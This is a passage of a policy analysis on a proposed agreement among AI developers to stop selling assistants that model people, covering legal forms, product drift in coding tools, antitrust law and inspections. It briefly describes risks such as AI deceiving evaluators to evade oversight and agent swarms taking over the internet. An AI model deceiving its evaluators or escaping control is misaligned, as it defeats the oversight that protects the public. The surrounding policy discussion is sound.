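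Amodei's five legislative principles of November 2026 cover risk assessments, mandatory testing, external evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton reports that testing would address biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other major national security risks. A government could block a release or an internal training run, but a model's knowledge of people alone wouldn't be a reason to do so.

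Amodei's framework is nevertheless the easiest to adapt. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that he now prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing, because they reward companies for making models safer. A legislature could add human modelling to the list of tested hazards. A first draft of the rule might read:

> No developer may train or sell a model that infers the emotions, intentions or choices of individual people better than an agreed baseline. Developers may use coded medical outcomes to make predictions about groups.

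### Code, licence, statute or treaty

The same rule can take different legal forms. The table shows how each might work for a restriction agreement.

| Form | Trigger | Exemptions | Penalty | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | All main developers sign | Each company interprets them | Lost trust, and rivals that stop complying | Whenever members leave |
| Licence | A company wants to train or sell above a set size | The regulator sets them in each licence | Loss of the licence | Every few years, with renewal |
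| Statute | A date, or similar laws elsewhere | The legislature writes them | Fines, court orders or prison | A date or a condition |
| Treaty | Enough named states ratify | States negotiate them, often for defence | Sanctions or loss of access to chips | After notice of withdrawal |

A code is the quickest option to agree on but the weakest, for the same reasons that Anthropic's promise to pause ended. A statute can bind companies that don't want to sign and protect members against charges of forming a cartel.

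Penalties have to be large compared with the gain from cheating. The AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the worked example, cheating raises A's payoff from 22 to 40 every quarter, so a single fine of that size would barely matter. The Sanders and Casar bill would allow prison sentences of up to 20 years in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). That might deter executives, but prosecutors and juries may hesitate to apply such a penalty if the rule's definition is vague.

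Loss of a licence is easier to impose and still expensive. If a defector loses its technical business, worth 10 per quarter, its payoff after discovery falls from 18 to 8. The ratio falls to 0.56, and the agreement survives a lag of 18 quarters. A regulator would have to be willing to revoke a licence even if hospitals and manufacturers depended on the company's technical models. Licence requirements can also vary with risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends tiers with increasingly strict standards, comparable to the five-tier American classification of drugs.

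Exemptions for research need particular care. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which is reasonable for a law about products. In a restriction agreement, the same exemption would let A build a human model in its laboratory and hold it in reserve.

A rule can expire on a date or when a condition is met. A defence bill reproduced by congress.wiki sets up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence and ends on December 31, 2027. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. A fixed date makes legislators look at the evidence again, but it also lets companies know when to have an assistant ready, which weakens the agreement as the date approaches. A condition avoids this, but if it is too demanding, the rule becomes permanent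 by default. Renewal every few years, decided well before the end date, might be a tolerable compromise.

A national statute also doesn't bind foreign developers. The MIRI draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. Casar told Roll Call that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. A statute could meet this objection by taking effect only when other named countries have passed equivalent laws, which would also give companies a common start date.

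### The case against a mandate

Nobody has shown that detailed human models cause the harm that a mandate would prevent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that Anthropic asked only for transparency in earlier years because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so strict rules could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now supports binding rules because he thinks some dangers, especially in cybersecurity, are clearly here. By that standard, it is too early to ban detailed human modelling. Supporters of a ban can reply that there is reason to act even without evidence of harm, because manipulation may be hard to detect once it happens and assistants become harder to withdraw over time.

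The harms of a mandate are much more certain. More than a billion people use assistants, and many rely on them for tutoring, translation, medical questions or help with a disability. A mandate would take assistants away from everybody, including people who face little danger of manipulation.

Reason objects that the Sanders and Casar bill would punish developers for what a system could do, not for harm it has done. By the sponsors' description, today's models already have some of the forbidden traits, and the criminal penalties extend to recklessness. Many laws restrict dangerous things, such as explosives, before anyone gets hurt, so the first objection isn't decisive. But explosives are easier to define than knowledge of people, which every useful assistant has to some degree. A criminal law on human models would give prosecutors a lot of discretion, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon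 shows how a government might use it against a company it dislikes.

American courts might also strike down a ban on conversation as a restriction on speech, though the law is unsettled. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

If a mandate stops companies from selling assistants, they may also put more money into other dangerous abilities. A system needs little understanding of people to find software flaws, design a pathogen or improve AI methods, and these are among the hazards Amodei wants governments to test for. A restriction agreement would therefore need separate rules on weapons, hacking and AI research, and these rules would reduce the income from technical products that makes compliance bearable.

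Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His objection only partly applies to a restriction agreement, which would let technical work continue. It is strongest if human models turn out to be militarily important, for instance in propaganda or negotiation.

These objections favour starting with a product rule that expires unless the legislature renews it. If the rule turns out to be a mistake, companies can put assistants back on sale within months. A training-data rule is more expensive to reverse, because developers would have to train new models. Without one, however, the members would all keep the human models that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

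## Stop technical tools from growing into assistants

A product rule depends on being able to tell a technical product from an assistant. That may be easy when the members sign, but it gets harder with every update. A developer can turn a technical product into an assistant by adding features that each have a sensible technical purpose.

### How a coding tool widens

Suppose the restriction agreement permits coding tools and A sells one. Programmers tell it what they want in ordinary language, often vaguely. "Make the sign-up page look more professional," for example, specifies almost none of the details. A tool that guesses what the programmer has in mind will sell better than one that replies with ten questions.

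OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) contains a small example. OpenAI asked two versions of its coding model to build a web page offering a yearly subscription. The newer one showed the yearly price as a discounted monthly price without being told to, which takes some knowledge of how shoppers react to prices. OpenAI also found that early testers were happier when the model understood their intent and asked fewer clarifying questions, though the analysis was informal and relied on simple text-matching rules written by the model.

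A's customers then want manuals for their programs, and writing a good manual requires anticipating what readers will misunderstand. A tool that has written the manual can also answer questions from customers, including angry ones. Their complaints produce a list of repairs, so A adds project planning, which requires judging who is overloaded and what a client will accept. The plans are in emails and spreadsheets, so A connects the tool to those as well. These additions turn the tool into an office assistant, even though A never launched one.

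B may notice all of this and still do nothing. In the worked example, B gets 22 per quarter while the agreement holds and 18 after it breaks down. Suppose each feature A adds lowers B's benefit from avoided harm by 0.5 per quarter. If B ended the agreement over one feature, it would give up 3.5 per quarter to punish A for a loss of 0.5. After eight such features, B gets 18, the same as it would without the agreement. By then B would probably have copied some of the features, which would make it awkward to complain about the rest.

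Members would also face financial pressure to broaden the tools they are allowed to sell. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that general-purpose models are becoming interchangeable, so their developers move into applications to pay for data centres. A member that has given up assistants has fewer applications to sell, which adds to that pressure.

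### From Claude Code to Claude Cowork

Anthropic expanded from a coding tool to an office product in less than a year. Programmers were already using its Claude models to write code, often through other companies' products such as Cursor, when it released Claude Code on February 24, 2025. Claude Code let programmers hand whole tasks to Claude from the command line.

According to *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic expected developers to use Claude Code for coding, but they soon used it for almost everything else too. Anthropic therefore released Claude Cowork on January 12, 2026, for people who don't program. A user gives Cowork access to a folder and sets it a task, such as turning screenshots into a list of expenses or scattered notes into a draft report.

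On January 30, Anthropic added 11 plugins to Cowork. Each is a bundle of instructions and connections to other software that adapts Cowork to a particular job. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* lists plugins for legal work, finance, sales, marketing, customer support and biology research. Later additions covered human resources, investment banking and wealth management, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic expands Cowork plugins across enterprise functions*. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat assistant.

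The underlying model was general from the start, while the packaging and the customers changed. According to Anthropic's product page, the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same day as Claude Code and advertised the model for writing, data analysis and planning as well as programming. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that he had long called Claude Code a general agent "disguised as a developer tool", because running commands on a computer covers almost anything a computer can do. He concluded that Cowork was much the same program with a friendlier interface and a safer place to run.

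### Codex joins ChatGPT

OpenAI's Codex went from a coding agent to a part of ChatGPT in just under 14 months. (OpenAI had also used the name for a 2021 system that translated ordinary language into code.) OpenAI's announcements, from *Introducing Codex* (2025) to *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), record the main steps. The right-hand column gives a reason a developer could offer a reviewer for each step.

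| Date | What OpenAI added | A harmless reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | An agent that writes and repairs code, without internet access | Programmers want help with code |
| June 2025 | Optional internet access | Programs depend on other software from the web |
| February 2026 | A model that also handles slides, spreadsheets and user research | Software teams do more than write code |
| April 2026 | Control of the user's computer, image generation, memory and more than 90 plugins | Somebody has to click through an app to test it |
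| June 2026 | Plugins for particular jobs, connected to 62 business applications | The data to be analysed is in those applications |
| July 2026 | The Codex app merges with the ChatGPT desktop app | One app is simpler than two |

OpenAI gave reasons for the February and April changes. *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) explains that letting Codex control the computer helps developers test apps and refine what users see. The same update let Codex remember personal preferences and suggest how to start the working day. A programmer would find this convenient, but doing it well requires a model of that particular person.

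Codex also started from a general model. Its first version ran on codex-1, which OpenAI made by training o3 further on real coding tasks. In September 2025, OpenAI followed codex-1 with a version of GPT-5 tuned in a similar way. For a while, then, its coding models were separate from its general ones. In February 2026 it combined the two lines in GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the coding ability of the Codex models and the professional knowledge of the general ones.

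The new model scored 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from 56.4% for the previous coding model, and 77.3% on a test of command-line work, up from 64.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests everyday tasks on a desktop computer, the score rose from 38.2% to 64.7%.

### Product drift and model drift

Neither company had promised to stick to coding, and both welcomed new customers. Their histories are therefore evidence of the commercial pressure to broaden a technical product, but not of how well a rule against broadening it would hold. A human-blind model would also expand into other work more slowly, because it would lack most of the knowledge that office work requires. Anthropic could add legal work to Cowork by writing text files, but only because Claude already had a lot of knowledge about law and lawyers.

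Cowork is an example of product drift, in which the model stays the same but the developer offers it for new uses. An inspector can detect this drift from outside by looking at the product's features, advertising and customers. Testing the model would not reveal it, because the model could already do the work.

GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to model drift, in which a specialised model gains general abilities. An inspector who looked only at the product might miss this, because Codex kept its name and was still used by programmers. To catch or prevent such drift, members would have to test every new version for knowledge of people before release, and forbid developers from merging a technical model with a general one. They would need a separate rule against deliberately retraining a technical model to serve people.

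Slowing model drift also slows product drift, because a developer can't sell abilities its model doesn't have. If the members rely only on a product rule and keep running their technical products on general models, those products will probably widen as fast as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did.

### Signs that drift is under way

Some signs are visible to anybody, while others require data from the developer:

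- Non-technical users grow fastest. The number of individual Codex users who weren't developers multiplied by 137 between August 2025 and early June 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. They started from a small base, so the growth rate should prompt a closer look and not a penalty.
- A new model improves more at office work than at technical work, as GPT-5.3-Codex did on some tests.
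- The product learns about individual users, for instance by remembering their preferences or the tone they like.
- The developer advertises to people who work with people. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* page offers to read a quarter's worth of sales notes and report which objections customers keep raising.
- Companies in other industries suffer. Brookings reports that shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell legal information among other things, fell sharply after Anthropic released its legal and financial tools. The fall was probably an overreaction, but investors had noticed that a coding company was entering a new market.

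### Measure what people use it for

Members can directly measure whether a technical tool is drifting into general use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label each Codex request as software development, other work or personal use, without any researcher reading the requests. Each user then received the label that appeared most often in the previous 30 days. When the researchers compared these labels with job titles for a small sample of OpenAI employees, the method had classified more than 90% of engineers as developers and more than 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

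An agreement should count requests instead of users. If it counts users, a programmer who spends 40% of their requests on emails still counts as a developer, so a tool could become much more general before the user figures changed.

The choice of average also matters. Among legal staff at organisations outside OpenAI, Codex produced 1.9% of the average person's combined output from Codex and ChatGPT, but 17.6% of the group's combined output, because the few who used Codex used it heavily. A developer allowed to choose its own measure would presumably report the lower figure.

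Measurement also has to be frequent. Inside OpenAI, Codex's share of output in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero in January 2026, about 20% by early April, and roughly 75% within another month. OpenAI was encouraging its staff to use Codex, so other companies may change more slowly. But an annual audit could easily miss such a rise until it was over, so monthly measurement would be safer.

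The main drawback is the loss of privacy, since software has to read what customers write. Sampling reduces how much it reads, and Johnston and colleagues based several of their estimates on 3% or 4% of users. Sorting vague requests by purpose is also a problem, because it takes a system that understands language and people fairly well, which is what members have agreed not to build. An outside auditor could run the classifier under tight restrictions. This would also be more credible than having developers measure themselves, as OpenAI did here with academics it paid as contractors.

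### Restrict functions, users and free text

An agreement can list the functions a tool may perform and forbid all others. The list has to describe results, such as "change a program so that it passes its tests", because the much broader permission to "run commands on a computer" would allow almost any office task. The list also has to cover extensions written by customers. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) explains that companies can adapt Cowork's plugins in plain language, without coding.

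A closed list of permitted functions slows honest research. Scientists constantly find unanticipated uses for their tools, and each would need an amendment to the list. Members could reduce the delay by letting a few hundred testers try an unlisted function while a reviewer considers it.

Members could also require a review whenever a product gains a new class of user. Cowork would have triggered one at launch, because Anthropic built it for people who weren't developers. It is harder to say when Codex would have triggered one, because office workers joined a product that programmers were already using. The rule should also include a threshold, such as 5% of users who don't do technical work. By June 2026, knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), so a review would have been overdue.

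Such a review shouldn't automatically lead to a ban. Biology teachers who start using a protein model are a new class of user, but their use doesn't make the model better at understanding people. The review would still delay their access, and the developer would have to find out its users' occupations.

Limiting free text is the most direct way to deal with vague requests, because a tool that accepts only structured requests doesn't have to guess what users mean. The limits would make a chemistry product somewhat less convenient and a coding product much less appealing. A milder rule would let people type freely but require the tool to ask when a request is ambiguous. OpenAI's testers were happier with fewer questions, so even this rule would probably reduce sales somewhat.

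Restricting only a tool's output is a weak substitute. Willison asked Cowork for an animated page that would encourage him to finish a blog post, and it made one with rotating motivational quotes and a button that set off confetti. The page was code, so a rule that permitted only code as output would have allowed it.

### Make the developer justify each addition

A should have to show that technical customers need a feature and that a narrower version wouldn't meet that need. If a reviewer instead has to prove that the feature breaches the agreement, A will usually win, because every step in the Codex table has a harmless explanation.

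In April 2026, for example, Codex's built-in browser was mainly useful for web pages that developers were building on their own computers, and OpenAI planned to let Codex control it on other sites later. A reviewer could have approved the browser for local pages and refused the expansion to other sites. But reviews like this favour large companies that can afford to prepare a case, and a cautious reviewer will sometimes reject a feature that scientists need.

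The reviewer should always compare a product with the version on sale when the members signed, not with last month's version, because modest updates can add up to a different product. In May 2025, Codex was an offline coding agent. Through updates that each looked modest, it became a program that operates the user's computer, remembers their preferences and suggests how to start their day.

Members also need a penalty smaller than ending the agreement, since B won't give up 3.5 per quarter over one feature. The reviewer could order A to withdraw the feature and pay the other members what it earned from it. The reviewer should be an outside body, because A would otherwise have to show its product plans to B. This baseline and monthly measurement would probably do the most good with the least harm to science, and members could reserve limits on free text for products that keep widening.

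## Make the agreement lawful under competition law

Monthly measurement, an outside reviewer and payments by members that break the rules would help enforce a restriction agreement. They would also help enforce a price cartel, and competition authorities know this. A and B are rivals that would be promising each other not to sell a product customers want. Unless a law requires or permits that promise, it is probably illegal in the United States and the European Union.

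### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways. Under the rule of reason, a court examines the facts and weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does. Under the per se rule, the court condemns the agreement without this inquiry because others of its type have almost always been harmful. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output usually get per se treatment.

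A promise not to offer general-purpose assistants closely resembles a limit on output, since members would cut their supply of a popular product to zero. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that courts might treat even an agreement to delay releases or limit capabilities this way. He also gives an example close to a restriction agreement, in which two leading laboratories agree that one will sell to businesses and the other to consumers. This is market allocation, which is normally illegal per se. Consumers in his example could still buy from one of the two laboratories, but under a restriction agreement neither would sell them an assistant.

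Section 1 covers only agreements, so A can stop selling assistants on its own. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement.

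The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times what they lost. If a court found that an agreement had cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each, a year's damages would come to $720 million after tripling.

This legal risk also makes the agreement less stable. Suppose it lowers each member's payoff in the worked example by 2 per quarter for as long as the agreement lasts. Then c falls from 22 to 20 and d from 40 to 38, while n stays at 18, and the longest detection lag the agreement can survive falls from six quarters to three. If the risk lowers payoffs by 4 per quarter, c falls to 18, the same as n, and members have no reason to stay.

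### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided competition was good for the public, so anyone who thought it too dangerous for a particular industry had to persuade Congress.

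Members of a restriction agreement would be making nearly the same argument, that competition to sell assistants is dangerous. They could lose even under the rule of reason, because a court might count only benefits to competition, not to safety. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. A lawyer could argue this, but a company would be taking a big risk if it relied on it.

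*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is slightly more encouraging. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Supreme Court normally treats limits on output as illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason here because some sports can't exist unless competitors agree on rules, such as the number of players. It still ruled against the NCAA, because colleges could play football without the television limits.

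Members could argue that human-blind technical AI also depends on cooperation between rivals, but a court would be hard to convince, because one developer can sell a chemistry model whatever its rivals sell. DeepMind, for example, built AlphaFold without asking other developers to stay out of chatbots.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

The most detailed scheme for joint restraint among AI developers comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

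1. Developers have their models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and also stops developing and deploying similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. Nobody publishes related research.
4. The developers investigate the capability and add safeguards.
5. They resume work only once they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

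Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each. In the first, developers promise nothing and pause only under public pressure, which raises little concern because there is no agreement. In the second, they sign a contract with each other, which a court could well hold illegal per se. In the third, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails a test. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output. In the fourth, a law requires the pause, and obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

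A restriction agreement could use the same four versions, with tests of how well a model predicts people instead of tests for dangerous capabilities. But it would be harder to defend than a pause, which covers particular models and ends when the safeguards are ready, because its members would give up a whole type of product indefinitely.

Felstead also identifies a dilemma for any version that involves an agreement. Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but they also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The inspection reports and penalty clauses that deter defection would be the plaintiffs' strongest evidence in court.

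Even a conditional promise is risky. If A announces that it will give up assistants provided that B does too, a plaintiff can call the announcement an offer and B's reply an acceptance. A would be safer making its promise conditional on a law that binds all the main developers.

### What European law adds

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. The European Commission applied this rule to BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014, the companies coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could drive between refills. The Commission found that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they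 had the technology to do so.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. It had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any price fixing or division of markets. In a similar case in the United States, the Justice Department accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

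Carmakers held back something that would have benefited the public, whereas members of a restriction agreement would say they were holding back something dangerous. This difference matters more to whether the agreement qualifies for an exemption than to whether it restricts competition.

Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by telling the Commission about the cartel. A defector from a secret restriction agreement could likewise report it, escape the fine and launch its assistant while its rivals pay. Members should therefore make the agreement public from the start. The Commission also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks. By analogy, members could probably develop common tests for human models, as long as each decided for itself what to sell.

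European law allows an agreement that restricts competition if the companies prove that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave competition in a substantial part of the market.

In 1999 the European Commission exempted an agreement among washing machine makers, who supplied over 90% of the European market, to stop making and importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines. But in 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected to a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to stop selling ordinary chicken. It calculated that shoppers would be willing to pay €0.82 more per kilogram for better animal welfare and a cleaner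 environment, but that the plan would cost them €1.46 more per kilogram.

These cases are more promising for a restriction agreement than the American ones, because the authorities weighed benefits other than competition. But nobody can yet measure the harm that human models cause, whereas the washing-machine makers could measure electricity use. The makers also kept competing on efficient machines. If all the main developers gave up assistants, little competition would remain in that market, so the agreement would probably fail the fourth condition. A European exemption also wouldn't protect developers from a lawsuit in California.

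### The slowdown of September 2026

The nearest real test concerned the pace of AI development, and nobody involved proposed giving up assistants or other products that serve people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. In the essay, he also called for independent auditors and global cooperation on rules, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*.

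Three rivals publicly agreed almost immediately. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Brewster's 2026 *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. President Trump was dismissive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

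Amodei recognized the legal problem and, in his essay, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain conversations about safety (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

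On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow improvements to competing products, and ask for treble damages and an injunction. They argue that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

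The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents or secret witnesses, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan notes that it doesn't accuse the companies of inventing their safety concerns. The complaint treats Amodei's precaution of requesting a waiver as evidence that they knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

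This evidence has weaknesses. Altman and Musk gave their opinion that the industry should slow down, but neither said in those replies what his own company would do. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough for a lawsuit without facts that suggest an agreement. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, although companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without an agreement. A signed restriction agreement would remove most of these difficulties, because plaintiffs could quote it as evidence.

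The companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration was hostile to the request, judging by the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (A company's moat is whatever protects it from competitors.) David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, replied that companies are free to slow down individually.

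The White House accord of September 29 did little to solve the legal problem, because its commitments are voluntary and official encouragement is no defence. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies for fixing prices, despite their argument that government officials had known of and approved their conduct. State attorneys general can also sue, regardless of the White House's position. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 of them urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

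By early December, there seemed to be no ruling on whether the September statements amounted to an agreement, and no new federal guidance on joint AI safety work. Earlier in the year, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. In mid-November, competition experts were still debating whether guidance would be enough.

### An exemption written for other dangers

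The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July, would create an antitrust exemption for agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

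Under the Schiff and Banks bill, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they start, naming the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if they failed to prove this, or if the restriction seemed likely to increase the listed risks overall.

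The bill's list of risks is the main problem for a restriction agreement because it doesn't mention manipulation of the public. It covers theft or misuse by hostile states, weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, self-improving AI and unauthorised access. Members could try to rely on loss of oversight, which includes deceptive activity by an AI system that makes the system harder to evaluate or control. This fits Kumar and Garrabrant's concern that a system with a human model is harder to audit, but not the case of an assistant that manipulates its customers while its developer can easily inspect it. A designer would need to have human modelling added to the list.

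The bill explicitly rules out price fixing, market allocation and boycotts in the part about sharing information, but not in the part about delays and limits. A cartel would still struggle to prove that safety was its sole purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, offered by Representative Bob Latta, exempts exchanges of information and assistance for coordinating such delays, while the Senate text also exempts the agreements themselves.

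### Whether Congress should grant one

Supporters argue that uncertainty alone stops companies from cooperating. Even if a court would eventually approve an agreement, a company's lawyers may advise against it because approval would take years of litigation. Sacks is right that companies can slow down individually, but Google and Anthropic both stopped doing so once ChatGPT was on the market. If restraint is useful only when every company shows it, permission to act alone does little to help.

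Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned whether companies can be sincere when they ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could sincerely want regulation and also want to cooperate with other companies until it arrives. But Ferguson has good reason to be careful, because an established company can benefit from both.

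Competition experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but favoured guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that reduced competition. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because the big developers had already shown they wouldn't put safety first. A third thought that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, they would soon have to accept other fashionable social goals.

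A restriction agreement could make every member richer if assistants lose money and the companies keep selling them mainly because their rivals do. OpenAI, for example, is still making large losses. Members might argue that, unlike a cartel, they would be giving up profit. That would be good evidence of sincerity if true, so they should open their accounts to whoever decides on an exemption. Congress could also limit the exemption to a few years and forbid members from discussing the prices of the technical products they still sell.

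### The lawful routes compared

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can legally do more joint safety work without a waiver than the debate suggests. He is probably right about testing and research. The table compares how well seven routes would work for a promise to forgo assistants. The times are rough estimates.

| Route | Protection | Time needed | Main weakness |
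|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | Strong, if nobody promises a rival anything | None | Nobody has to continue |
| Standards body | Moderate for writing tests | A year or more | Can't safely ban a product |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Uncertain | Months | Still links A's output to B's |
| Business review letter | Moderate against the Justice Department | Often months | Doesn't stop private or state lawsuits |
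| Agency guidance | Moderate against federal agencies | Months to years | The next leadership can withdraw it |
| Statutory exemption | Strong, if members meet its conditions | Depends on Congress | Members may leave whenever they like |
| Statute that compels the conduct | Strongest | Depends on Congress | Hardest to pass |

A standards body could define what counts as a human model and how to test for one. American law requires courts to judge such a body's work under the rule of reason, but this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research similar treatment and limits damages to the actual loss if the partners notify the government. Members could use the Act to develop tests together, but not for the promise itself, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell. Felstead suggests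 amending the Act to allow restrictions that are tied to specific risks, limited in time and open to review.

In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to sue over a proposed agreement. It can decline to answer or change its mind later. Just Security notes that such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an emergency, but the delay matters less for a restriction agreement, which would take months to negotiate anyway. A bigger limitation is that neither a letter nor guidance would have stopped the private plaintiffs who brought *Buist*.

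Agencies can also withdraw their guidance. In 2000 the two federal agencies published guidelines that described "safety zones", such as one for collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market, but they withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. The leading AI developers would be far above that share in any case. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, is somewhat hopeful because Ferguson opposed the withdrawal, but Ferguson did so before he expressed his doubts about the companies' request.

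The best way to make a restriction agreement lawful is a statute that requires the restriction, because no company can opt out of it. An exemption would only permit members to agree, so A could still leave when assistants became too tempting. Rivals may lawfully lobby together for such a statute, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act doesn't cover joint petitions to the government. While they wait, they could develop tests under the research law and ask for a business review of their separate contracts with an auditor.

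The statute would have to cover the whole arrangement, because companies are safe from competition claims only when they do what the law requires. If it banned assistants but didn't mention inspections, penalties or shared revenue, members that arranged those among themselves could still be taken to court.

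## Check that a model cannot model people

If a statute requires inspections, an inspector has to work out whether a member's model really is human-blind. If A's chemistry system writes a tactful apology or correctly guesses why a customer is angry, that one example is enough to show that it isn't. It is much harder to show that the system has no human model, because the inspector has to rule out every way it might reveal one, including ways nobody has thought of testing.

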